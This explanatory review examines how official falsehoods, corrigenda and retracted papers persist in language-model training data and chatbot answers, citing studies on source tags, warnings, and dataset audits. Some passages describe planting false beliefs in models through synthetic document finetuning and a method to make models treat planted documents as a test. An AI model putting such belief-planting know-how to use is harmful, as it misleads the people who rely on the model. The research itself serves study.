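Even if a developer could find every official falsehood, deleting them all might be a mistake. A model that wasn't trained on a false claim may not recognise it when a user repeats it. If someone asked, "Why did the ministry say no one was hurt?", a model trained only on accounts of the four deaths might wrongly reply that the ministry never said so. Historians also need a record of the falsehoods. The confident stories about Iraqi weapons are the best evidence of what American newspapers told their readers in 2002, and a corpus without them would give a false picture of the period.

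One reply is that a filter can keep the debunking and drop the original. The inquiry's report might read, "On the day of the explosion, the ministry announced that no one had been hurt. Four people had died." A model could learn from that passage what the ministry claimed and that it was false, without training on any copy of the press release. For a thoroughly refuted falsehood, this seems to answer the worry about recognition.

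Current models are weakest at a task the filter depends on, which is telling pages that support a false narrative from pages that only discuss it. Tonneau and colleagues found that smaller models tended to treat any page on the subject as support for the narrative. These mistakes were most common on subjects that a page can discuss factually without endorsing anything, such as Russia's law against "gay propaganda". People make the same mistake. When human coders disagreed, a third coder decided 62% of the time that the page did not support the narrative. The study grouped debunkings with neutral and unrelated pages, so it didn't measure how many debunkings a filter would remove. But a filter is likely to remove some by mistake, because a debunking has to repeat the claim it rebuts.

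A corpus may also contain few debunkings to keep. Fact-checkers' sites supplied under 1% of the pages in the study, even though the researchers had searched for well-known propaganda. News reports can rebut a claim too, but in a small language, a developer who mistakenly deleted a handful of pages might lose most of the explicit corrections.

How much the reply helps also depends on how the developer deletes text. To delete a particular claim, a developer has to know that it is false, so there is usually some evidence against it to keep. A developer can block a website or a topic without knowing which claims are false. Tilde's topic filter removed Russian text about the war whether or not anyone had rebutted it, and would have removed a rebuttal in Russian along with the claim.

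Deleting a page from a training corpus doesn't delete it from the archive, which weakens the historians' argument. Common Crawl keeps its copy, and Li and colleagues have released their 118 million state media articles for researchers to study. But the argument still applies to models such as ChronoGPT, which are built to reflect what people could have read in a given period. Removing that period's official falsehoods from their training data would defeat the purpose.

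For a general chatbot, deletion makes most sense for the surplus copies of a heavily repeated claim, since the model needs only a few copies to recognise it. A developer could also label those few as false, provided that the labels affect what the model learns.

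## Whether models heed warnings and signs of a poor source

If marking false text worked, a developer could keep the ministry's press release in the corpus without teaching the model that no one was hurt. The ministry's name or web address might be enough of a mark, if training leads a model to give less weight to sources that are often wrong. Or the developer could add a warning to the page, such as "The following statement is false." Most tests of either idea use finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of documents.

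### Random tags for good and bad sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn which source is reliable and then treat that source's new statements differently. They invented two sources and tagged each with a random six-character string, so that what the model already knew about a real newspaper wouldn't affect the results.

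The model was a version of Pythia, an open family, with 2.8 billion weights. The facts concerned 4,000 famous people, and the researchers replaced most of their names with random aliases. The experiment had two stages and a test:

1. In stage one, the model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions with answers. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant roughly "according to the source qwerty, xyz is Cleopatra". If the definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted it, so xyz was a queen. If it had the unreliable tag, they never did. For example, a definition might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK.
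2. In stage two, the same model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers followed the new definitions more often when those definitions were tagged as reliable. It had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them when answering. By analogy, a model trained on many of the ministry's past denials, along with the inquiries that refuted them, might absorb the next denial slightly less.

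Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small but significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with size, probably in part because larger models store more of the facts needed to identify a false definition. It disappeared when the alias came after the person's name. When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a third tag that was new to it than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to rely more on definitions with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain it.

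They also tested tags that were imperfect guides to accuracy, with the good source right 95% of the time and the bad one wrong 95% of the time. The model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition was true, and absorbed the good source's false definitions more than the bad source's true ones. Relying on the tag is reasonable on average, but it would also make a model more likely to accept a single false denial from a usually accurate ministry.

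The model probably could not have identified a definition's source afterwards. In the standard setup, a simple classifier that examined the model's internal values while it answered could not determine which tag the definition had carried. The model seems to apply the discount while it is learning and then lose the tag.

### Formal prose and famous names

Real pages have no such tags, but their style is some indication of their source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote five biographies of each in one style and five in another, with details that conflicted between the styles. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on both sets and checked which version's details the model gave a higher probability. If style had no effect, each version would get the higher probability 50% of the time.

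Models favored newspaper style over social media style 60.7% of the time and over the style of novels 63.9% of the time, but over that of scientific reports only 50.3% of the time. They favored correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

This preference can lead models to favour an official falsehood over the truth. The first true report of the explosion might be a misspelled post from a worker at the factory, while the ministry's false account appears in a polished press release.

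Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that models favour certain styles because text in those styles tends to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added plain biographies that backed one group or the other. When the added biographies backed both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. When most of them backed one group, the model also favoured that group's statements about people the added biographies didn't cover.

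So a model seems to learn how reliable a source is from how well that source agrees with other text. If forty newspapers copied the ministry's denials, the ministry would look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of much the same risk from conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found much less sensitivity to sources. They planted false claims in a model with 70 billion weights using synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. This made no clear difference to how far the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken acceptance on some tests, but doing so also made the documents more generic.

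The results may be compatible, because the documents in this experiment were all consistent with one another. In the other two studies, the training data contained conflicting statements, and the source or style helped predict which would fit. A famous name may add little when tens of thousands of documents contain the same claim and none contradicts it. An official falsehood that the whole press has repeated is in roughly the same situation.

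### Web addresses in pretraining

Common Crawl records the address of every page, so a developer can put the source in front of the text with almost no extra effort. Gao, Wettig and colleagues did this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), while pretraining models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% used the text alone, so that the finished model would also work without addresses.

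With this method, a model with 1.6 billion weights averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match that score. Gao and colleagues hypothesise that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources.

In one check, replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7%. The model could still have learned which sources were reliable, since the tags in the earlier experiment were random too. In another, short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%, even though a topic is a poor guide to whether a page is accurate. Most of the gain may therefore come from grouping similar documents together.

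Other results on labels differ. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that training on 60 billion tokens with full URLs matched training on 100 billion without them, while quality scores and topic labels produced no noticeable speed-up. The detail of the labels may matter, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that models trained with more detailed quality and topic labels represented the subject of a document more effectively.

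These studies measured general ability, which is a poor guide to whether a model absorbs fewer falsehoods. The closest evidence is the TruthfulQA score in Gao and colleagues' main comparison, which was 35.2% without addresses and 38.5% with them. Ordinary training on more data reached 37.8%, and the researchers ran each version only once, so the addresses may have contributed very little.

The models did learn to associate an address with a kind of text. When the researchers put a trivia site's address before common-sense questions, the model got 60.9% right, compared with 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer could use this to steer answers towards the style of better sources. But an address identifies only the site where the crawler found a page, so official text copied onto a machine manufacturer's site would carry the manufacturer's address.

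### Many copies against a better source

How much does repetition matter when a model has no information about sources? Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

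share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution the program that generated the errors could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

The sum matters because simpler measures can make a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose half the reports of the explosion say that four people died, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives "four" a probability of 50% and each wrong number 5%. It will choose "four" over any one of them, even though it gives true reports no extra weight.

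With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights, so training slightly favoured the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length, so the model had no preference for the correct answer. The result was about the same in models with up to 3 billion weights, although training slightly favoured the truth over one false rule of a different design.

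An official falsehood resembles the consistent rule because newspapers that copy one press release all repeat the same mistake, whereas rumours about the explosion may give many different death tolls.

Krestnikov then varied the share of examples that gave the consistent false version. At 60%, the model preferred that version in 72% of comparisons, and at 80%, it preferred it in 90%. These were small models trained on maths, and news stories contain clues that equations lack. Still, the results give no reason to expect training to pick out a true minority account just because it is true.

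The best evidence on how models weigh repetition against reliability comes from putting conflicting claims in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, each with an invented source. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media accounts.

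Repetition reversed this order. All 13 models preferred a social media account's table to the government's when the account's table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government's when two accounts shared a single table. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered more than the number of accounts sharing it. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough. Further training one small model and instructing it to consider the sources cut the effect by up to 79%.

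In this experiment, repetition worked against the government's account. But both preferences favor the ministry's denial, because it comes from a government and forty newspapers repeat it.

### Warnings in the training text

An explicit warning should be easier to learn from than a source's track record, because the model doesn't have to compare documents to see that something is wrong. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested this by finetuning Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on documents about invented people and events. In one set, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had a warning before and after it, and one warning said that the text "contains claims that did not occur in any form".

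The finetuned models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, and removing the warnings made little difference. Earlier researchers named this effect negation neglect. The effect also extends to behaviour. Penman cites the same researchers' finding that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden copied the behaviour almost as often as one trained on unlabelled examples.

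The same kind of model handles such a warning correctly in a prompt, so the failure lies in how finetuning turns text into changes to the weights. Penman suggests that the warning may be too short compared with the document. Training rewards the model for predicting every token, and hundreds of tokens describe Sheeran's victory as fact. A model can predict most of those well without using the warning.

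Penman's remedy leaves the text alone and changes the training update. In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each weight. Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction to the gradient before the weights change. Penman trained these networks as follows:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, answered questions about a document with the document in its prompt and a statement that the content was fictional.
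2. Another copy, the student, trained on documents about the same subject with no warning, while Goggles corrected its gradients.
3. The student answered the same questions without seeing a document. Software compared its probabilities with the teacher's and adjusted Goggles to bring them closer.

Goggles was trained to reduce

L = KL(claim) + λ · KL(unrelated)

added up over several points in the student's training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term covers questions about the invented subject. The second covers unrelated questions, where the student should answer as the original model would, and discourages Goggles from making the model treat everything as fiction. Penman set λ to 1, so both terms counted equally.

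Penman then froze Goggles and used it to train models on subjects that Goggles had not been trained on. The table shows how often the models treated the invented content as false. The last column shows the results for a second version of Goggles, which taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test.

| Invented subject | No warning | Warning in the text | Goggles: "fictional" | Goggles: "planted" |
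|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% | 99% |
| A dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 people and things from different fields | 7% | 12% | 94% | 98% |

Penman puts the overall figure with Goggles at roughly 91%. The models did about as well as before on two general tests, and their knowledge of real facts close to the invented ones barely changed.

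The "planted" version is especially relevant to official falsehoods because it taught the model where a claim came from. When models rejected the claims about the dentist, their answers named the planted source 79% of the time, and their answers to neutral questions never mentioned it. A similar version might teach a model that the ministry made a claim and that an inquiry refuted it. But each message needs its own version of Goggles, which took about 190 hours of computing on specialised chips, and Penman didn't try one for official statements.

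In-context distillation also works. It trains the student to match the teacher directly while the student learns the documents, and it reached 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. Unlike Goggles, which can be reused, it needs new questions and teacher answers for each subject. Neither method finds the false documents, so a developer would still have to identify them first.

Goggles also hasn't been tested in pretraining. Penman used it with one fairly small model and trained only a small set of added weights. The 9% figure also comes from finetuning, which concentrates many documents about one invented subject in a short course of training. In pretraining, the ministry's denial would be mixed with billions of other pages, some of which might contradict it. Models might also learn what a standard warning means if it appeared on millions of false pages, as they did with the random tags.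 The finetuning results are a good reason not to assume that a warning will work, but they can't show how well one would work if a developer used it consistently from the start.

### Fact-checks that repeat the claim

A fact-check usually has to repeat the claim it denies. Suppose a website publishes, "Claim: no one was hurt in the explosion. Verdict: false." If the verdict has as little effect in training as Penman's warnings did, the page serves as one more copy of the false claim.

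Most fact-checks should do better than Penman's documents, which presented the false claim as true for most of their length and denied it only at the start and end. A good fact-check spends most of its length on the evidence against the claim and describes what happened instead. The morgue's records and the names of the dead give the model true statements to learn, even if the word "false" has little effect on it.

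The form of the denial may matter too. In an informal finetuning test posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false. They accepted the claims significantly less when a credible expert disputed them, or when the text attributed them to a known writer of fiction. The post's explanation is that these framings look more like the model's earlier training text. This is one person's experiment, but it suggests that "The inquiry's chief engineer said the ministry was wrong" might work better than a one-word verdict.

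Despite the results for warnings, Morgan Wack may therefore be right to have suggested to NPR that fact-checks can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. For a model that answers from its weights, the safest fact-check probably opens with "Four people died in the explosion" and mentions the ministry's denial once, with its source. It would still be outnumbered forty to one unless other newspapers repeated the correction as widely as they had repeated the claim.

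## Whether official corrections reach datasets and answers

Unlike a fact-check, an official correction comes from the publisher that made the error, which should make it easier to use. Once the ministry has admitted that four people died, a developer no longer has to judge who was right, and for some kinds of text, software can read public databases of corrections. But a correction usually changes only one copy of a text, and often none.

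### Notices that leave the first version in place

An official correction is a published notice that changes or withdraws an earlier text, and institutions have different names for it. The United Nations' *Corrigenda and reissues* defines a corrigendum as a document that corrects errors in an earlier document. A corrigendum's reference number is the original's number followed by "Corr.1", and the UN doesn't issue one just to fix minor typographical errors.

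The European Union publishes corrections to its laws, called corrigenda, in the Official Journal, where the laws also appear. It leaves the original text unchanged, so readers have to combine the two. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, does this in consolidated texts, which merge an act with its later amendments and corrections. But according to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, these texts are only for documentation and have no legal effect. Someone building a dataset who wants the authentic version of a law may therefore choose the one that contains the error.

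Many corrigenda correct a law in only one language, because a translator made the mistake. *Facing Translation Errors* (Prieto Ramos, 2020) used corrigenda from the EU, the UN and the World Trade Organization to study such mistakes. A rule can be wrong in French and right in English from the day of publication, so a chatbot could learn two different rules from the same law.

Internet standards, known as RFCs, never change after publication, so their editor lists errors separately as errata and marks the confirmed ones "Verified". A scientific journal that no longer stands behind a paper retracts it, usually leaving it online with a notice. The website Retraction Watch keeps a public database of retracted papers.

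| Kind of correction | What the publisher does | Where the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigendum (EU, UN) | Issues a separate document | In the original, which stays unaltered |
| Erratum (internet standards) | Adds an entry to a public list | In the standard and every copy of it |
| Retraction (journals) | Marks the paper as withdrawn | In copies held by archives and databases |
| Newspaper correction | Edits the web page, usually with a note | In reprints and earlier crawls |
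| Withdrawn government page | Adds a banner or removes the page | Under the banner, or in copies elsewhere |

### One article, four crawls

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article saying no one was hurt in a factory explosion, and Common Crawl copies the page in March, April and May. In June the newspaper changes the sentence to "four people died" and adds a note at the end. Common Crawl then copies the page again.

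Because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, all four copies can enter the corpus, including the three wrong ones. If nothing else in the corpus mentioned the explosion, training would push the model towards giving the false sentence a probability of about 75%. After two more crawls, the corpus would contain as many corrected copies as wrong ones.

Reprints make this worse. Suppose five other sites reposted the article in March and never updated it. June's crawl then contains five old copies and one corrected one. The corrected copy differs from the others by only a sentence and a note, so the software treats all six as duplicates and keeps one. If it chose at random, the corrected version would have a one in six chance of being kept. If the five sites had instead rewritten the story enough that the software didn't detect the duplication, all the copies would be kept, and by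 June the corpus would hold 23 wrong copies and one right one.

Removing duplicates across all the crawls wouldn't help either. The software would keep one version of the article, and the method doesn't favour the corrected one.

A corrigendum leaves the original page unchanged, so each new crawl can add another copy of the error. The correct wording is in a separate notice, which may contain little else besides the words it replaces. To learn the correct rule, a model would have to connect the notice with the law, which appeared elsewhere in its training data. A filter that removes very short pages may also discard the notice before training.

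### Corrected errors in four datasets

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) is the fullest measurement so far, covering EU law, internet standards and retracted science in four public datasets. Gracia registered each step and its expected result in advance, and reports both the checks that passed and those that failed.

The first dataset, EurlexResources, is a collection of EU legal texts for training language models. Gracia took corrections that affected only the French, Italian or English version of an act and searched for the passage in the dataset's copy. For 2,082 corrections, Gracia could determine whether the copy had the wrong wording or the right one. In 1,989 of these (95.5%), the dataset still had the error.

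That figure is less surprising than it looks because EurlexResources contains acts as the EU first published them. Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents checked. The result mainly confirms that nobody added the corrections later. It also depends on a search rule that Gracia lengthened after the first version got only 24 of 30 test cases right. The revised rule got 30 out of 30 on a new sample.

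Many corrections are trivial, so Gracia classified a random 100 of them by what they changed. In 46, the correction altered the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and without it only 20 remain. These four examples are all from acts still in force:

| Act | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
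| Directive 2002/15/EC, on working time in road transport (French) | Keep records for at least one year | At least two years |
| Directive 2014/95/EU, on company reporting (Italian) | An average of 500 employees | More than 500 |
| Regulation 767/2008, on the EU's visa database (Italian) | The Commission keeps the records | The Management Authority keeps them |
| Directive 96/9/EC, on the protection of databases (Italian) | Investment in obtaining, verifying and presenting the contents | Obtaining, verifying or presenting |

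Taken literally, the first Italian version of the company reporting rule would apply only to firms with exactly 500 employees, and most readers would notice the error. The French error about road transport is harder to spot because one year is a plausible period for keeping records of drivers' hours, and someone who checked a chatbot's answer against the original directive would find the same figure there. The damage is limited because haulage firms have to follow the national law that implements the directive, but a student or lawyer comparing the two could easily be misled.

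Errors like these have also spread across the web. In the French and Italian parts of FineWeb2, Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors (7.0%) still in their wrong form. A further check reduced the count to about 116. For 113 of the 124, the confirmed page was outside the EU's websites, so correcting the EU's pages wouldn't fix most of these copies. The 7.0% is a minimum, because Gracia read no more than five candidate pages for each error. It isn't comparable with the 95.5%, because the legal dataset was built to contain these acts, whereas most web pages wouldn't be expected to quote them.

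The result for internet standards is weaker. In a sample of about 1/150 of FineWeb, 60 of 2,321 verified errors appeared on pages crawled more than a month after someone had reported the error. One of the 60 was a wrong option number for DHCP, the system that assigns network addresses to computers. Only two of the 60 remain under a stricter count that uses the date the erratum last changed instead of the date it was reported, although many of those last-changed dates come from a 2019 reorganisation of the database.

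Retracted papers are far more common. Gracia matched the titles of 38,422 of them against peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training models, and estimated that about 12,200 were in it. In a sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. peS2o contained almost half of the retracted health and biology papers Gracia looked for, the highest share of any field.

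A retracted paper isn't necessarily false. Among the matches, the retraction notice cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised finding may still be correct, in which case learning it doesn't make the model less accurate. But 22% involved businesses that sell fake papers or manipulated peer review, and 17% involved duplicated or manipulated images.

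Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 in a citation database. Of those, 53% had been cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was only one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. Still, each new article that relies on a retracted result can carry it into a later training corpus without the retraction notice.

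### Which version models give

Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answers differed between the first version of an EU law and the corrected one, and asked them to five models without giving the models any documents to consult. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, which runs on an ordinary computer, to Qwen3 235B. None is a leading commercial chatbot.

In 168 of the 295 answers, the model gave neither version. This was rarely caution, since only one answer admitted that the model didn't know. Of the other 127 answers, 57 (45%) gave the wrong version. Many of these answers concern the same few questions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 31% and 60%. The error rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the rest. Size made little visible difference.

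All five models got one point wrong. They said that a regulation on plastics that touch food makes a test with a particular liquid optional. The first version of the regulation did, but the current version requires the test.

A rate of 45% is close to chance, so Gracia tested whether the models could recognise the right version when they saw both. Gracia showed the same five models each pair of passages in both orders and asked which passage applied.

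| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
| The same, plus dates and the labels "original text" and "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

Even the 53.4% probably overstates how well the models could tell the versions apart. The four larger models picked the second passage 82–95% of the time, and always doing so would score exactly 50%, because each version came second in half the trials. With labels, the same four models were right 99–100% of the time, while Mistral 7B was right 65% of the time.

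The labels made the task very easy, since the word "corrigendum" nearly states the answer. The result is still useful for retrieval, because most models can identify which version of a law applies if a chatbot's software fetches both and passes on their dates and status. Gracia acknowledges that the result is not evidence about labels in training data. Penman's finetuned models ignored warnings in their training documents, although the same kind of model heeded such a warning in a prompt.

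Gracia tested one version of the idea that the models gave wrong answers because they had learned from datasets like EurlexResources, and found no support for it. The test compared a general model that fills in missing words with a copy trained further on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources. If the errors had passed from the dataset into the model, the legal model should have favoured the wrong wording more often. It did so in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model.

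The test also lacked a comparison with passages that the EU never corrected. Models may simply be bad at the fine detail of EU law, and might do just as badly when choosing between a correct rule and an invented one. The models ran without web search, so the 45% doesn't apply to a chatbot that looks up the law first.

A more general weakness is that the study relied on one AI model, Claude, to write the questions, judge the answers and classify the corrections, and the main check on its work was more readings by the same model. The only human reviewer was a law student who looked at the published examples and a few other passages. Six of the study's quality checks failed, though Gracia then changed the method, measured the error or dropped the claim. Gracia also co-founded a company that is developing the measurement tool. The counts of wrong passages in datasets are the most reliable part,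 because anyone can search the same files for the same words. The results on models' answers need repeating with more questions and human judges.

### Replacing the text

Gracia proposes that each document in a dataset carry a link to its correction. EUR-Lex already links acts to their corrigenda, the editor of internet standards publishes errata in a form that software can read, and Crossref, which registers academic papers, does the same for retractions. With such links, a dataset builder could drop, replace or flag the faulty text.

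Replacement looks best for EU law because it works whether or not flags affect what a model learns. The builder would use the consolidated text, which has "at least two years" where the rule belongs. This would take little work, but consolidated texts also include later amendments, so a model trained only on them couldn't describe the law as it stood in an earlier year. Uncorrected copies would also remain on other websites.

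A retracted paper has no corrected version to replace it, so a dataset builder has to either remove it or keep it with a notice. Evidence suggests that models handle such notices poorly.

### Whether models know which papers were retracted

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the papers had attracted heavy coverage in the press, on Wikipedia or on social media, and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Both conditions made it more likely that the training data mentioned the retractions.

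GPT-OSS-120B identified 29 of the retracted papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%. For comparison, Thelwall asked the models about 34,070 papers from eight journals, nearly all of which had never been retracted. When given the full text, the models wrongly called a sound paper retracted in about 0.1% of usable answers.

All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had clearly learned something. But they often had the details wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from and how the researchers processed the measurements. In many of the wrong answers, the model replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. It seems to have searched the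 abstract for a notice without using anything it had learned.

Because few papers are retracted, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If one paper in a thousand were retracted, a model that flagged 18% of retracted papers and 0.1% of sound ones would flag five or six sound papers for every retracted one.

The comparison papers were also mostly obscure, and nothing would lead a model to associate an obscure paper with scandal. A harder test used the work of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt.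 On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The chatbots had apparently linked retraction to the name as well as to particular papers. A model that learned about the ministry's false denial in the same way might start treating the ministry's true statements as doubtful.

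A model also has to take corrections into account when nobody asks about retractions. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and GPT-4o-mini gave 73% of the papers an average score of at least three out of four.

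The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some of the claims may be true despite the retractions, but one, about the earliest known species of cheetah, was certainly false because the species' only fossil was a forgery. The journal had retracted that paper in 2012. The model's answers were more cautious on claims about COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, which people had argued about far more in public.

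An accident in that study fits well with Gracia's labelled test. Two papers in the original sample had a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the researchers noticed only when they saw the scores, 1.01 and 1.13 out of four. GPT-4o-mini evidently took account of a retraction when it was given the notice.

Chatbots often miss retraction notices even when they can search the web. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer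 all five correctly for any paper. SciSpace included a retracted paper without warning in its overviews for eight of the 15.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may rely on databases that don't update when a journal retracts a paper. In that case a search only retrieves another uncorrected copy. Their scoring was strict: an answer that called a paper "heavily criticised" counted as wrong if it didn't mention the retraction. The sample of 15 papers is also too small to rank the tools with any confidence.

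### Government pages that stay online

Researchers can study corrections in EU law and science because both have public lists of them. Withdrawn government statements and newspaper corrections are the cases closest to the ministry's denial, but they are the least measured. No published study appears to have counted them in a training corpus or tested systematically whether the withdrawals and corrections change chatbots' answers. The only evidence is individual cases and a few accounts from the people who run the websites.

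One case comes from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. When someone asked Google what it cost to set up a charity, its AI summary gave fees of £40 by post or £13 online. The fees for registering a company had been £124 by post and £100 online since February 2026. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) explains that the main page on the government's website, GOV.UK, was correct. The summary had drawn on an old, neglected page that mentioned charities. The old fees were presumably right once, so the summary repeated a superseded statement without its date.

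Old pages stay online partly because nobody feels entitled to remove them. Wilson (2026), in *Content isn't static*, describes trying to find out who was responsible for pages at the same department. Reorganisations had moved subjects between ministries, and staff were reluctant to delete pages they hadn't written and whose purpose they couldn't trace, so they kept them online by default.

When a department withdraws a page from GOV.UK, the text stays online at the same address, with a banner explaining that it is no longer current, according to *Retire outdated content*, the site's guidance for its editors. The page disappears from the site's own search results but not from Google's. Google can also lead people straight to a file attached to the page, where they wouldn't see the banner. Editors can unpublish a page altogether, but normally only for a particular reason, such as a publishing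 error or the existence of a better page.

Di Tunno and Starr's team found 150 pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. They decided against banners because they had seen people skip them and wanted to be sure that AI systems wouldn't use the pages. They redirected the addresses instead, in some cases to a notice at the National Archives. A reader asked whether AI crawlers could still copy the archived versions, which would leave the old text available to AI systems, but nobody replied.

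Chatbots also sometimes take figures from old press releases even after the main guidance has changed, Di Tunno wrote in reply to another comment. Releases are dated, so a careful reader would not assume the figures were current. Di Tunno also wrote that Microsoft's Copilot had wrongly told owners of holiday homes that they needed a certain energy rating, but that its answer improved after the department published a new page on the subject. With only one before-and-after comparison, it's hard to rule out that Copilot itself had changed.

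A government that builds its own chatbot has more control. GOV.UK Chat answers only from guidance on the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot's software filters pages by metadata before the search, to favour authoritative and current ones. It then ranks the results partly by document type, so that newer and more relevant pages come first. The account gives no figures for how often outdated text still gets through, and the neglected pages Wilson described are the least likely to have correct metadata.

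Preferring the latest official version also assumes that officials change their pages to make them more accurate. The CDC said its November 2025 page on autism corrected an earlier claim that, according to the agency, wasn't "evidence-based". A dataset that automatically replaced old official text with new would have swapped a sound statement for a misleading one.

### Newspaper corrections

An error in the press can appear in an AI answer within hours and disappear almost as fast. In 2025 the media critic Margaret Sullivan mistakenly said in a conversation that Patrick Soon-Shiong, who owns the Los Angeles Times, had attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Google's AI summary soon repeated this as fact, citing the conversation. Kennedy (2025), in *How Margaret Sullivan’s erroneous slip of the tongue*, found that after Sullivan published a correction, the summary said he had not attended, explained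 where the error came from and linked to her newsletter.

This case was favourable because Sullivan's correction was prominent, stated the error in full and concerned a claim that few others had repeated. The improvement also depended on a live search, and chatbots that can search don't always do so. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied that it had happened, in a test described by Columbia Journalism Review. A newspaper's correction would not change an answer produced without a search.

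Full Fact's trial comes closest to measuring whether corrections reach chatbots' answers. Its staff asked several chatbots about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. Full Fact lists 39 errors, 33 from the first round and six from the second. One of those six was a new error, in which Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Most of the errors seemed to go away once a fact-check was online.

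But chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so some errors would probably have disappeared without a fact-check. A control group of claims that Full Fact left unchecked for a few days would have shown how many. Google and OpenAI also objected that the tests used developer access instead of their ordinary apps, and Google said some of the models were out of date. More importantly, a fact-check is a whole article with the claim in its headline, whereas a newspaper correction is often one sentence at the foot of a page.

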